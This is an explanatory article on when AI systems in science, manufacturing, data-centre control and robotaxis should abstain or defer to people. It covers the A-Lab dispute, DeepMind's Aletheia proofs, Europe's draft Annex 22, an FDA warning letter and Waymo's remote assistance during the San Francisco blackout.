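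Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the other 300 compounds. They are the ones least like anything the company has already tested, and a company looking for a new kind of drug may want exactly those. Dropping them by default steers research back toward familiar chemistry. A better default is to test a random sample of, say, 50. Some may work, and all 50 results will extend the model's domain.

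### Simulating atoms

Simulating how a material behaves requires calculating the forces on its atoms at each step. Density functional theory (DFT), a method based on quantum mechanics, does this well but slowly. A machine-learning model trained on DFT results is much faster, but it can be badly wrong when the atoms move into an arrangement unlike its training data. The next step starts from the wrong positions, so the errors can build up.

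Many simulations therefore defer to DFT while they run. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of this and related methods. In the basic version, the program checks the model's uncertainty at every step. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the simulation pauses, DFT calculates the forces for that arrangement of atoms, and the model learns from the result before the simulation continues. Because each deferral adds training data, the model should need fewer of them as the simulation goes on.

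One measure of uncertainty is the *extrapolation grade*, γ. The model describes an atom's surroundings as a list of numbers, and a set of reference lists forms a square table, A. To grade new surroundings, the program puts them in place of each reference list in turn and finds the largest determinant that results:

$$\gamma = \max_i \frac{|\det A_i|}{|\det A|}$$

With two numbers per atom, the determinant is an area. If the reference lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they span an area of 1. Replacing either one with (0.5, 0.5) gives an area of 0.5, so γ is 0.5 and the atom is close to the model's training data. Replacing one with (3, 1) gives an area of 3 or 1, depending on which is replaced, and γ is the larger value, 3.

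A grade above 1 means that the model is extrapolating. Above about 10, the arrangement is too extreme for the simulation to rely on the model even temporarily. A program can continue if the grade is below 1, continue but save the arrangement for a later DFT calculation if it is between 1 and 10, and stop if it is above 10. It can continue between 1 and 10 because a slightly wrong force in a simulation harms nobody and the step can be rerun.

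Chepkasov and colleagues find that choosing calculations this way often cuts the number needed for a given accuracy about tenfold when the model is built for one material. Some simple systems needed fewer than 100 calculations. A committee of water models trained on 814 calculations could describe liquid water, several forms of ice and the surface where water meets air.

The uncertainty signals are weaker than these savings suggest. In several recent comparisons, disagreement within a committee was only weakly related to the true error, and uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most. The field also has no standard way to show that uncertainty-based selection beats a well-chosen random sample.

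Because the training arrangements are selected for being unusual, an error rate measured on them could be far from the error rate in use. A researcher who wants to set the threshold with conformal prediction should collect a separate, random sample of arrangements from the simulation. The method makes the model match DFT, which is itself an approximation, so only an experiment can show whether DFT describes the material correctly.

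### Running experiments

The best-known dispute about an AI system's claims in chemistry concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Machine-learning programs planned experiments, robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products. The team reported 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, at 21 experiments a day (Chemistry World, 2024).

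The software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that appears when a powder scatters X-rays. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues repeated the analysis and concluded that the laboratory had probably discovered nothing new. They later published their critique in a journal as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues).

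One objection was that the software fitted the patterns badly and misidentified some products. The other was that the A-Lab's predictions included only ordered crystals, in which every element has a fixed place. Many known materials are disordered, with two elements scattered at random over the same positions. According to Palgrave, two-thirds of the predicted compounds were just ordered versions of materials already known to be disordered.

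A stricter confidence threshold might not have caught this error. If the software considers only ordered structures, its list won't include the correct structure for a disordered product, but an incorrect one can still fit the peaks well. The system would have needed a "none of these" option or a person who knew what was missing. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not part of the dispute, thought that a knowledgeable human was still needed to determine what the laboratory had made.

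Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied with more data and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reported, in *Author Correction*, a manual re-analysis that outside reviewers examined. It confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound from the discussion because the training data had included it by mistake. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

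The correction supports Ceder's claim that the A-Lab usually made the materials it set out to make. It doesn't support what most readers took from the original paper, that the laboratory had discovered dozens of new materials. A material's identity and novelty need separate checks, because a clear diffraction pattern cannot show whether someone described the same material decades ago.

The automatic analysis may well have been good enough for choosing the next experiment, where an error leads to another attempt. The team could have relied on it alone during all 357 or so experiments and sent only the 41 claimed successes to a specialist before publication. Judging by the later re-analysis, the specialist would have marked about a tenth of them as undecided.

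### Claiming a result in mathematics

Checking a long mathematical proof can take a specialist days or weeks. Google DeepMind designed its research agent Aletheia to spare specialists some of that work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with three parts, one that writes a proof, one that looks for mistakes and one that revises. The cycle repeats until the checking part approves a proof. If the agent reaches its limit on attempts first, it returns nothing.

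The agent's best-documented test was FirstProof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians released in February 2026 before publishing their own solutions. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent, built on different Gemini models, and asked experts to judge the results.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
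| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |
| 2, 9 and 10 | Right | Right |
| 5 | Right | Misread the question |
| 7 | Wrong | Right |
| 8 | Inadequate | Right, according to 5 of 7 experts |

Both versions had 60% coverage. Version A was right on four of its six answers and version B on five, so their selective risks were 33% and 17%. With so few answers, even version B's true share of right answers could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

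Feng and colleagues count all six problems as solved, taking the better answer to each. They note that they used their own expertise to choose between the answers. A mathematician who received two conflicting proofs of problem 7 would still have to find out which one was wrong.

The wrong proof of problem 7 shows how an error can survive several checks. The proof used a counting rule that holds only for spaces that are finite in a certain sense, without showing that its space was. Another Gemini program ran a final check, rated the proof fixable and revised it, but the flaw remained. The same check did catch a wrong answer to problem 3 from version B. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the flawed proof to test a checker based on GPT-5.4. The researchers first cut the text to the part with the original error and added an assumption that specialists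 take for granted, because the checker was otherwise likely to object to something other than that error.

Repeated checking has a further weakness. If a checker misses 10% of wrong proofs and the agent submits ten different wrong proofs, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

if the misses are independent. Problem 7 needed more rounds than usual to pass and about ten times as much computing as the team had seen before. Version B's proof was right all the same, so a long struggle doesn't show that a proof is wrong. But a reviewer would benefit from knowing whether a proof passed on the first attempt or the tenth.

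OpenAI took the opposite approach and submitted an attempt at every problem, which gave experts ten proofs to read instead of Aletheia's six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says at least five were probably right, including those for problems 4 and 6, on which Aletheia returned nothing. OpenAI had also expected its proof of problem 2 to be right, but changed its view after experts examined it. The comparison isn't a clean test of abstention, because the models differed and OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies or asked for clarification after hearing from experts. It's also unclear whether Aletheia discarded any correct proofs, since it may not have found any for the problems it left unanswered.

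The effort of checking proofs adds up when anyone can submit one. Scientific American reported that the great majority of FirstProof submissions seemed to be convincing nonsense.

### Seven hundred open problems

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the agent Aletheia 700 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia used a weaker model than those later used for FirstProof. It returned 212 answers, and the mathematicians could grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically right, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

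The next table compares this run with Aletheia's other results. Different versions of the agent produced them, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

| Test | Answered | Right, out of answers graded |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 29 of 30 | 98% |
| Doctoral-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| FirstProof, version A | 6 of 10 | 67% |
| FirstProof, version B | 6 of 10 | 83% |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 32%, or 6.5% as Erdős intended |

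On the Erdős problems, Aletheia abstained most often and was still wrong most often. This can happen even if its checker works equally well on easy and hard problems, because right proofs are rarer on harder problems. Suppose the agent had found right proofs for 70 of the 700 problems and wrong ones for the other 630. A checker that passed 90% of the right proofs and 22% of the wrong ones would let through 63 right and 139 wrong, which is close to what the mathematicians found. An error rate measured on exercises therefore can't predict the error rate on open problems.

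The filter still reduced the number of answers the mathematicians had to look at for each one that was right in the intended sense, from about 54 to about 16. The slowest part of the work was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether the problem meant what it seemed to mean, rather than checking correctness.

Eight of the 13 answers matched or identified solutions already in the literature, and the team thought none of the other five was enough for a research paper. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and the database sometimes wrongly labeled problems "open".

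AI systems have since improved greatly at research mathematics, but human readers still find weaknesses in their written proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems and had about 30 specialists referee the answers. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten. The referees repeatedly noticed that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A reviewer with little time should probably start where the argument suddenly becomes brief.

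That test offers little evidence about abstention because its rules required ten solutions from each system. The only missing solution was due to a technical fault.

### When a program can check the proof

Mathematicians can avoid relying on an AI system's confidence by having it write the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small, well-tested program then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on August 1, 2026, OpenAI released results from its model Astra on ten open problems, with Lean certificates for all ten.

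Wrong answers do less harm when they can be caught automatically. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and accepted only formally verified solutions. The systems solved five, with a success rate of about 3% per attempt, or roughly $10,000 per solution. A 97% failure rate would be intolerable if a specialist had to read every attempt. With automatic checking, each failure costs $300 of computing but takes none of a specialist's time, so the agent has no reason to hold back an unlikely proof.

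Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written. All 63 of Aletheia's technically correct answers might have passed a formal check, but 50 of them (79%) addressed a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend. In one case the flaw was in Erdős's own paper, and the database had copied the problem accurately. A formal check also can't show whether a result is new. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny share of published mathematics exists in Lean, which limits what a proof can build on.

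Because software can check formal proofs, a mathematics department could let its AI systems submit as many as its computing resources allow and have its experts review only the few that pass. The experts would first read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and decide whether it expresses the question they wanted answered.

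## How do these policies fit factories and process plants?

A mathematician can leave a doubtful proof on the desk for a week. A line that fills 100 vials a minute may produce another doubtful vial every ten seconds, and a chemical reactor keeps reacting while its operators confer. Engineers therefore have to settle in advance what happens to every case that the system does not decide. They can build the policy in seven steps:

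1. List every decision the system makes or influences.
2. Give each decision a default action, and work out how long that action stays safe.
3. Estimate what errors and reviews cost, and calculate the thresholds from those costs.
4. Name a reviewer, set a deadline for the reply, and decide what happens if nobody replies in time.
5. Test the system and the reviewer together on cases with known answers.
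6. Keep re-checking a random sample of the cases that the system accepts.
7. Before any change to the model, the equipment or the product, decide which of these steps to repeat.

### A policy for the vial line

The table lists four decisions on the vial line, with invented times.

| Decision | Default action | How long it stays safe | Who decides | If nobody replies in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
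| Release or scrap a doubtful vial | Hold it in the tray | 20 minutes, until the tray is full | Inspector | The line stops |
| Keep running after three similar cracks in an hour | Stop the line | 4 hours, until the unfilled medicine gets too warm | Quality manager | Staff move the medicine to cold storage |
| Ship the batch | Keep it in cold storage | 2 weeks, until hospitals run short | Quality manager | A deputy takes over |
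| Use a new lamp or a new kind of glass | Keep the old one | Until spare lamps or old glass run out | Engineer and quality manager | People inspect every vial, at 6 a minute |

Doubtful vials arrive at six a minute, so a tray with room for 120 fills in 20 minutes if the inspector is away. The factory should set the inspector's reply deadline earlier, perhaps at ten minutes, so a second inspector can get there before the line stops.

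Many process plants have nothing like a holding tray, and in some of them stopping everything is dangerous. If a reactor gives off heat, shutting down its cooling pumps could cause an explosion. The default there must be to stop adding ingredients but keep the pumps running, which is safe only while the plant has power and cooling water.

For an inspector who can check six vials a minute, the release threshold is 0.0016 and the scrapping threshold is 0.0096, as calculated earlier. Both assume a 5% miss rate, so the factory has to measure the actual rate.

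*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) suggests a model for that measurement. Drug factories already run trials in which operators fill vials with a nutrient medium instead of medicine, under normal conditions and with the usual interruptions. If microbes grow, the whole process fails the trial, whether the room or someone's technique caused the contamination.

The vial factory could do the same by mixing 200 cracked vials into ordinary production. Suppose the camera scraps 120 of them, releases 4 and sends 76 to the inspector. If the inspector misses 5% of those, about 4 more get through, so the line misses 8 of the 200, or 4%. But the 76 are the vials the camera couldn't classify confidently, and they may be harder for the inspector too. If the inspector misses 15% of them, about 11 get through, and the line misses 7.5%. A factory that tested the inspector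 separately, on ordinary cracked vials, would then underestimate the line's miss rate.

The factory has to plan time for re-checking released vials. An eight-hour shift fills 48,000 vials, and examining 300 of the released ones takes 50 minutes at six a minute. If a fault raised the defect rate among released vials to 1%, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one defective vial. Smaller increases would take weeks to detect.

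Reviewing cases one at a time also misses some errors, as it did when an AI tool misgraded deviations at one site run by Sachin Bhandari's client. The company then tightened its change control, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and staff now need a formal change and an assessment before they use the tool at any site whose data it was not trained on.

A new lamp is the same kind of change. If glare made the camera scrap 40 more vials in every thousand, the line would lose about 1,900 more vials a shift. A chart of vials scrapped per hour would show the jump on the first day, before anyone knew which verdicts were wrong. Testing a few hundred vials of known quality under the new lamp before fitting it would cost less than finding the problem in production.

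### How many vials does a test need?

Suppose the factory wants to promise that no more than 1 in 2,000 released vials is defective. If the true rate is p, the chance of examining n released vials and finding no defects is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

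Setting 3/n equal to 1/2,000 gives 6,000 vials. If the factory allows for some defects, the test has to be larger.

| Defective vials found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Vials needed to support 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 12,600 |

The factory has to choose a row before it starts testing, because extending the test each time a defect turns up gives a bad system several chances to pass by luck.

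Good systems can also fail the test. A line that releases one defective vial in 4,000 has half the promised maximum defect rate of one in 2,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 6,000 vials without a defect. Testing 30,000 vials and allowing up to eight defects raises that chance of passing to 66%, while a system at the 1 in 2,000 limit still has less than a 5% chance. A manufacturer that budgets for the smallest possible test therefore needs a system far better than its target to have a good chance of passing.

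The same rule applies to missed defects, so a factory may have to fill hundreds of thousands of vials to collect enough cracked ones for a test. Making defective vials on purpose is quicker, but a crack from a hammer may be easier to see than one that forms as the glass cools.

All these figures assume that the test vials are independent and resemble the ones the line will fill later. Six thousand vials from one supplier, inspected in one afternoon under one lamp, give little assurance about another supplier's glass. The figures also assume that someone knows the right answer for every vial. If an inspector misses 5% of defects, the test results will look slightly better than they should.

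### What Europe's draft rules ask for

The draft Annex 22 of July 2025 would make much of this procedure official guidance for drug manufacturers. It covers AI models in *critical* applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

Under the draft that PIC/S published, a system under test should log the model's confidence score for each prediction, where applicable. A manufacturer could use this log to tabulate coverage and selective risk. The model should also have a threshold that restricts it to suitable cases. But the draft doesn't specify who decides the "undecided" cases or how soon, so a factory could comply and still have no plan for a backlog of them.

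Once the model is in use, the manufacturer should measure whether the model's inputs are drifting from those it was designed for. That could raise an alarm about amber glass even if the camera's confidence scores stayed high. After any change to the model, the process or the objects it examines, the manufacturer should decide whether to test again and document that decision. The final test should not include vials used to train the model.

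The draft also lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person. In return, the manufacturer must define that person's responsibility, monitor their training and the consistency of their work, and keep records. For critical processes, the person may have to review every output. Bhandari considers the human review requirements harder to meet than the testing requirements, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

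Consistency alone is also the wrong measure. Bhandari's client had a quality team that was perfectly consistent because it approved everything. The trade-off is hard to defend unless the manufacturer also tests reviewers on cases with known errors.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that requiring people to review every output might discourage companies from using machine learning. It preferred automatic monitoring that sends anomalies to specialists. That would save much work, and reviewers who see fewer cases may look at them more carefully. However, the misgraded deviations did not look anomalous individually, so a factory that took this advice would still need random samples and comparisons between sites.

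### Should language models stay out of critical decisions?

The most disputed provision of Annex 22 is its exclusion of certain models. The annex applies only to models that are *static*, meaning they stop learning before use, and *deterministic*, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Under the annex, language models and other generative AI should not be used in critical applications. When they are used in other work, qualified staff have to make sure that the outputs are suitable.

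ISPE asked regulators to permit such models in critical uses when a manufacturer can justify them with a risk analysis. It argued that risk comes in degrees, while the draft sorts every application into critical or non-critical without defining a "direct impact". The missing definition matters when, for example, a language model only summarizes earlier deviations for a manager who decides whether to ship a batch, because leaving out the relevant deviation could change the decision.

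Determinism is a poor guide to reliability. A camera that misreads glare as a crack will do so every time, while drug companies already control biological tests whose results vary. Pawar and colleagues found that language models often repeat the same wrong answer, so getting the same output twice is weak evidence that it is right.

Drapeau gives better reasons for caution, based on the draft's own controls. A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text and may not describe how it reached that answer. The probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true, so the system may not return "undecided" when it should. The company that hosts the model may change it without the manufacturer noticing.

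None of these objections applies to every language model. A manufacturer could resolve the last by running a fixed copy on its own computers, and largely resolve the first by collecting new test cases after training ended. The confidence problem is the most serious for a policy of abstention. A manufacturer could use a separate signal and measure it on the task, but that takes much more work than setting a threshold.

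Drapeau expects the outcome to matter less than both sides think, because a person will have to answer for the final decision either way. Drapeau proposes qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and testing that person on specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Any change to the person, version or task would require reassessment. This standard is sensible, but it depends on reviewers detecting the errors. Drapeau concedes that they may not be able to see some failures in a finished text, and that automation bias makes the problem worse.

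The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group drafted the annex with PIC/S, received about 1,300 comments on it. In February 2026 industry associations asked for more flexibility on language models, and regulators took no position (EMA, 2026). By May the inspectors' chair, Brendan Cuddy, was more open. He said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafting group would consider judging a model by its effect on products and patients instead of by whether it is deterministic.

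The agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1 to collect evidence about *guardrails*, the checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included how to ensure timely escalation when guardrails fail or detect uncertainty, and whether there are critical decisions that no combination of guardrails and human oversight can adequately safeguard.

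When a guardrail detects uncertainty, the factory can hold the batch, call a named person and set a deadline, but it can't escalate errors that the guardrail misses. Suppose a model summarizes 10,000 batch records and makes a serious error in 200, and the guardrail flags 180 of those. The other 20 pass, and a reviewer who re-checks 300 of the summaries that passed has only a 46% chance of finding even one of them. Where 20 such errors would be unacceptable, the factory would have to check every record in some other way, which may remove the reason for using the model.

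In February the agency expected to publish a final text by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. Drapeau reports that the inspectors planned to send the text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which fits the later date. On November 4, Annex 22 was still a draft and still contained the exclusion.

### The duty that an AI agent never mentioned

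On April 2, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a homeopathic drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and had not reviewed them to make sure they were accurate and met manufacturing rules.

Investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without *process validation*, which shows that a process reliably makes products that meet their specifications. The company replied that it had not known validation was legally required because its AI agent never mentioned it.

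The agency did not forbid the company to use AI, but if production resumes, an authorized person in the company's quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this purpose. The company had already stopped making drugs, although some of its unexpired products were still on the market.

AI was not to blame for everything that went wrong. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), thought the agency objected to the lack of review and not to AI drafting. Richardson also thought nobody at the company knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognize what was wrong. This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. A compliance consultant told NutraIngredients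 that it was the first to discuss in detail how a company used AI in its quality system (*FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, 2026).

The letter contains the company's explanation but none of its questions to the agent. If the company asked only for specifications and procedures, the agent did not abstain on process validation, because nobody had asked about it. In that case, there was also no confidence score to compare with a threshold and no "undecided" result to send to a person. The company treated the agent's silence as information, but the agent may never have considered validation.

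The usual measures can't detect a legal duty that an agent overlooks. Suppose 40 duties apply to a factory, and the agent writes flawless documents for 39 of them. Grading only those documents gives 100% coverage and a selective risk of zero. Checking them against the list of 40 duties would reveal the missing one.

Reviewing each document, as the agency requires, may not be enough either. Hubmayr points out in *What You're Not Told by AI* that a polished procedure can omit a basic step such as process validation without any sign of a gap. The reviewer needs a list of duties from another source, such as the regulations or a qualified adviser. Staff can then ask the agent about each duty separately, so that it can either answer or abstain by saying it doesn't know.

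An agent could also point out duties that nobody asked about, and a good one often would. But when it mentions nothing, the user can't tell whether it checked and found no problem or never checked. Asking the agent for a list of what it examined, with the rule behind each item, would help a knowledgeable reviewer spot omissions. It would have helped the Michigan company much less because, by Richardson's account, nobody there could have judged whether the list was complete.

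### When a simpler controller takes over

In a process plant, there may be no time to ask a person. *Fallback control* therefore keeps a simple, proven controller ready beside a learned one. The learned controller runs the plant while conditions are safe, and the simple one takes over when they approach a limit. In the terms used for the vials, the system defers to another machine, whose action is the default.

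The handover has to happen early enough for the simple controller to succeed. For a room full of computers, let T be the highest safe temperature, r the fastest the room can warm up, d the time between checks, and s the time the simple controller needs to restore cooling. It then has to take over at

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T - r\,(d+s)$$

Suppose the limit is 27°C and the room can warm by 0.3°C a minute. With five minutes between checks and four more to restore cooling, the room could warm by 2.7°C, so the simple controller has to take over at 24.3°C. Checking every minute would raise this threshold to 25.5°C and give the learned controller a wider temperature range in which to save energy. Control should return to the learned controller only at a lower temperature, such as 23°C, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate every few minutes.

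The main advantage of this calculation over a confidence threshold is that it does not use the learned controller's confidence. The fallback takes over at 24.3°C even if the controller's confidence in a terrible decision is very high. However, if the thermometer sticks at 22°C, nothing triggers the handover, so the fallback should have its own sensor.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments from 2022 on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The learned system recommended target settings, such as temperatures, and the buildings' existing controllers carried them out. When the learned system had no safe action, it handed control back to the existing sequence of rules. It only adjusted the targets of trusted equipment, which limited how bad its mistakes could be.

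Google's data centers are a well-known example of AI control over cooling. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that Google and DeepMind built a system in 2016 that recommended settings. Two years later, a new version controlled the cooling directly under operators' supervision. Every five minutes, according to Cooling Post, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The data center's own control system then checked the actions independently of the cloud software before carrying them out. According to ITOps Times, there were eight safety mechanisms in total.

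The direct system's improvement began at 12% and reached about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge*. Google had earlier reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from the recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim because it was not peer reviewed and others could not reproduce it. These figures are more useful as evidence that direct control was workable than as an estimate of how much another data center would save.

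More recently, a learned controller saved 14% to 21% of energy in a data center in normal operation (Zhan and colleagues, 2025, cited in the same paper). The controller learned from records of past operation instead of by trying out actions on live equipment. This avoids dangerous experiments, but it gives the controller little evidence about settings that operators never used, and a fallback is most valuable for those settings.

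Correcting unsafe actions also seems to work better than relying on training to prevent them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a method that first trained a controller to imitate existing practice, then adjusted any unsafe action before it reached the equipment. This reduced temperature violations much more than building safety into the training reward did, and it still saved substantial power. The review also warns that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

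Energy savings alone don't show how safely a controller operates. A plant should log every fallback and its cause, since a controller that triggers a fallback several times a day may be saving energy by running close to the limits.

Some controllers now keep learning after installation. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes one that sets the valves of a building's heating and cooling system every five minutes and learns each night from what happened. A fixed safety envelope limits what it can do. A separate model estimates what would have happened without the controller's decisions, so operators can tell whether the controller helped. There is a provable limit on how much any single corrupt reading can influence the controller's forecaster.

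Annex 22 would keep such a system out of critical drug manufacturing, because it learns nightly and is therefore a dynamic model. The argument for an exception is that safety depends on the envelope, which the factory can test once and leave unchanged. This works for a quantity such as temperature, which a sensor can measure before any harm occurs, but not for the camera, because nothing on the vial line measures whether a vial the camera has just released was cracked.

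Engineers can test a controller before giving it any control. *LC-Opt* (2025), which simulates the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, proposes a *shadow mode*, in which the new controller receives live data and makes decisions that are logged and compared with the existing system's but not carried out. If the results are good, the controller runs a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

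Shadow mode shows what the controller would have done next, but not where the plant would have ended up after hours under its control. This limitation hardly matters for the camera, because its decision on one vial doesn't affect the next vial. The factory could let it assess every vial for a month while people made the real decisions. The inspector would still not have worked with a camera that refers only doubtful vials for inspection, so the factory would have to run the joint test afterwards.

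## What happened when driverless cars asked people for help?

A driverless car that stops to ask for help may be standing in a traffic lane while it waits for an answer. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs a large system through which its cars ask people for help. Investigators, city officials and the company have described how the system works and two occasions on which it failed. In San Francisco, people answered the cars too slowly, and in Austin, a person gave a car the wrong answer.

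### How a car asks for help

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driving software asks an agent for specific information, uses or rejects the agent's advice, and keeps control of the car throughout. In Lange's terms, this is closer to the total evidence view than to preemptionism, because the agent's answer is one reason among others.

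On February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. A message typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and an American center, or 0.25 seconds if the agent is abroad.

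The 70 agents include a team in the United States that handles emergencies. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The child reported minor injuries.

Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often people help their cars. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate coverage, the share of decisions the cars make alone.

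Waymo's staffing sets only a loose limit on how often its cars can ask for help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents who were never idle could answer 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so they could ask for help once every three miles. If each request took five minutes, they could ask once every 28 miles.

The companies also told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Several said that a car that can't reach an agent in time is often designed to pull off the road by default.

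### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but it sometimes asks a human agent to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

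SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure almost certainly counts stops, not cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials at a March 2026 hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, so some cars must have stalled more than once. The cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, although ordinary traffic jams may have caused some of the stops.

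People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two. SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

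Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports that view. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not adapted them to a much larger fleet.

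### Why the queue grew

Waymo has not said how many requests its cars sent during the blackout or how long each one took, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose that 70 agents serve 1,000 cars in one city and that each request takes 30 seconds. The agents can then clear 140 requests a minute. If every car asks once in ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the agents keep up. If every car asks once in five minutes, 200 arrive, and the number waiting grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes at that rate, the wait for a new request is

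$$\frac{10 \times (200-140)}{140} \approx 4.3 \text{ minutes}$$

This calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, a car waiting for an answer may not send another request, so the queue would stop growing once enough cars were stuck. The table shows where the queue would settle if each car drove for a fixed time after every answer before asking again.

| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars being helped | Cars waiting | Average wait |
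|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 952 | 48 | 0 | None |
| 5 minutes | 700 | 70 | 230 | 1.6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 280 | 70 | 650 | 4.6 minutes |

In the last row, the queue is stable only because nearly three-quarters of the fleet is standing still.

Years of ordinary days would not reveal that 70 agents are too few for a blackout, which makes every car in the area more likely to ask for help at the same time. If 1,000 cars ask independently and send 100 requests a minute on average, the number in any one minute typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100. Chance alone would almost never produce more than 140, so 70 agents would seem more than enough.

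An event that triggers requests for help can also make help harder to get. The San Francisco outage disrupted the cellular networks that cars need to reach an agent. Emergency crews were calling Waymo about stalled cars while agents were dealing with the backlog, and the people who might have moved those cars had fires to fight.

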